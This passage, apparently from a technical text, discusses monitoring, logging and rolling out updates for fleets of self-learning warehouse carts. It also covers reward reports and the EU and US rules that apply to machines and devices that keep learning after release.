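When each cart in a fleet learns alone, every cart soon has its own policy. Engineers then learn little about the other carts by testing one, and when a cart has an accident, they may not know which policy it was running. They should therefore give each update its own identifier and store it with the log. To measure how much the policies differ, engineers can give all the carts the same 1,000 recorded observations and collect the resulting commands. If each command consists of three one-byte numbers, each cart has to send only 3 KB. A cart should return to the approved version if its commands differ too much from that version's.

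Complete logs are often too large to send. At 20 steps a second, two small colour images per step come to about 14 GB per cart per shift, or 1.4 TB for 100 carts. Carts can instead keep the last 30 seconds in memory and save them when something goes wrong. This records only events that a sensor detects, so carts should also save some trips at random. Rare faults appear slowly in that sample. If 100 carts make 8,000 trips a day and an undetected fault affects one trip in 1,000, a 1% sample will include its first case after about 12 days on average.

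Rare faults also become regular in a large fleet. If 100 carts each drive eight hours a day, an accident that happens once in 10,000 hours will happen about every 12 days. The accidents may also cluster. If all the carts have the same policy and it fails on wet floors, many of them may fail on the first rainy morning. This is a reason to release an update to different sites on different days, even after a successful small trial.

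Gradual drift is easy to miss when engineers compare each week with the one before. If contacts rise by 2% a week, each weekly change looks small, but after a year the rate has nearly tripled. Engineers should compare each week with a fixed starting period, using the change detectors described earlier. They can also leave an old, approved policy on a few carts. If contacts rise on those carts as well, the building or the tyres have probably changed. If contacts rise only on the learning carts, the learning is the more likely cause.

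### Reward reports

Logs record what a device did but not what its designers wanted it to do. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed reward reports to document this. A reward report describes the purpose of the system, the reward and how the designers measure it, the people the system affects, known ways to fail, and the results of tests. It also includes the conditions that should trigger a review and a list of changes. The designers are meant to update it for as long as the system is in use.

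The cart's report could record that each contact carries a penalty of 5, that the sensor covers only the front, and that someone must review the penalty if the warehouse begins to store fragile goods. With such an entry, someone might have caught the glass problem, where the reward went out of date although the software had not changed.

There is little evidence of how well such reports work in practice. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports themselves for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control system. These examples show that people can fill in a report, but not that doing so prevents failures. Companies may also be unwilling to publish a full report. Jain's account of Cursor Tab includes much of the same information but leaves out the actual reward.

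### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two rules specifically for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A cart that avoids an aisle, and so never collects the data that would correct its mistake, has this general kind of feedback loop. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the rules. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

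The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

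Products on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The preamble to the Omnibus extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model. It doesn't specify whether learning after sale can count as a design change. Routine updates within documented limits probably wouldn't count, but a new reward or a larger network might.

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machines such as the cart, because the Omnibus moved the EU Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's annex. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including the one on feedback loops, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. That list doesn't include Article 43(4), but the result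 may be similar, because the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan.

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and includes rules for machines that learn. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions, and nothing the machine learns may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

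Whether these stricter rules apply therefore depends largely on which part of the cart learns. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, software meant solely to optimise performance has no safety function. The rules would probably not cover a program that learns the quickest route, but they would cover one that learns when to brake for people. The Omnibus also lets member states allow tests of such machines in real conditions, if they first adopt a framework with safeguards. This could give manufacturers a legal basis for trials with a small group.

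In December 2022, the US Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new application. In its guidance for devices with AI, the FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether updates will be automatic, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between sites. The maker of an insulin pump could specify a range of doses within which the pump may learn, and the tests that each update must pass. If the pump could learn any dosing policy, the possible changes would be very hard to describe in such a plan.
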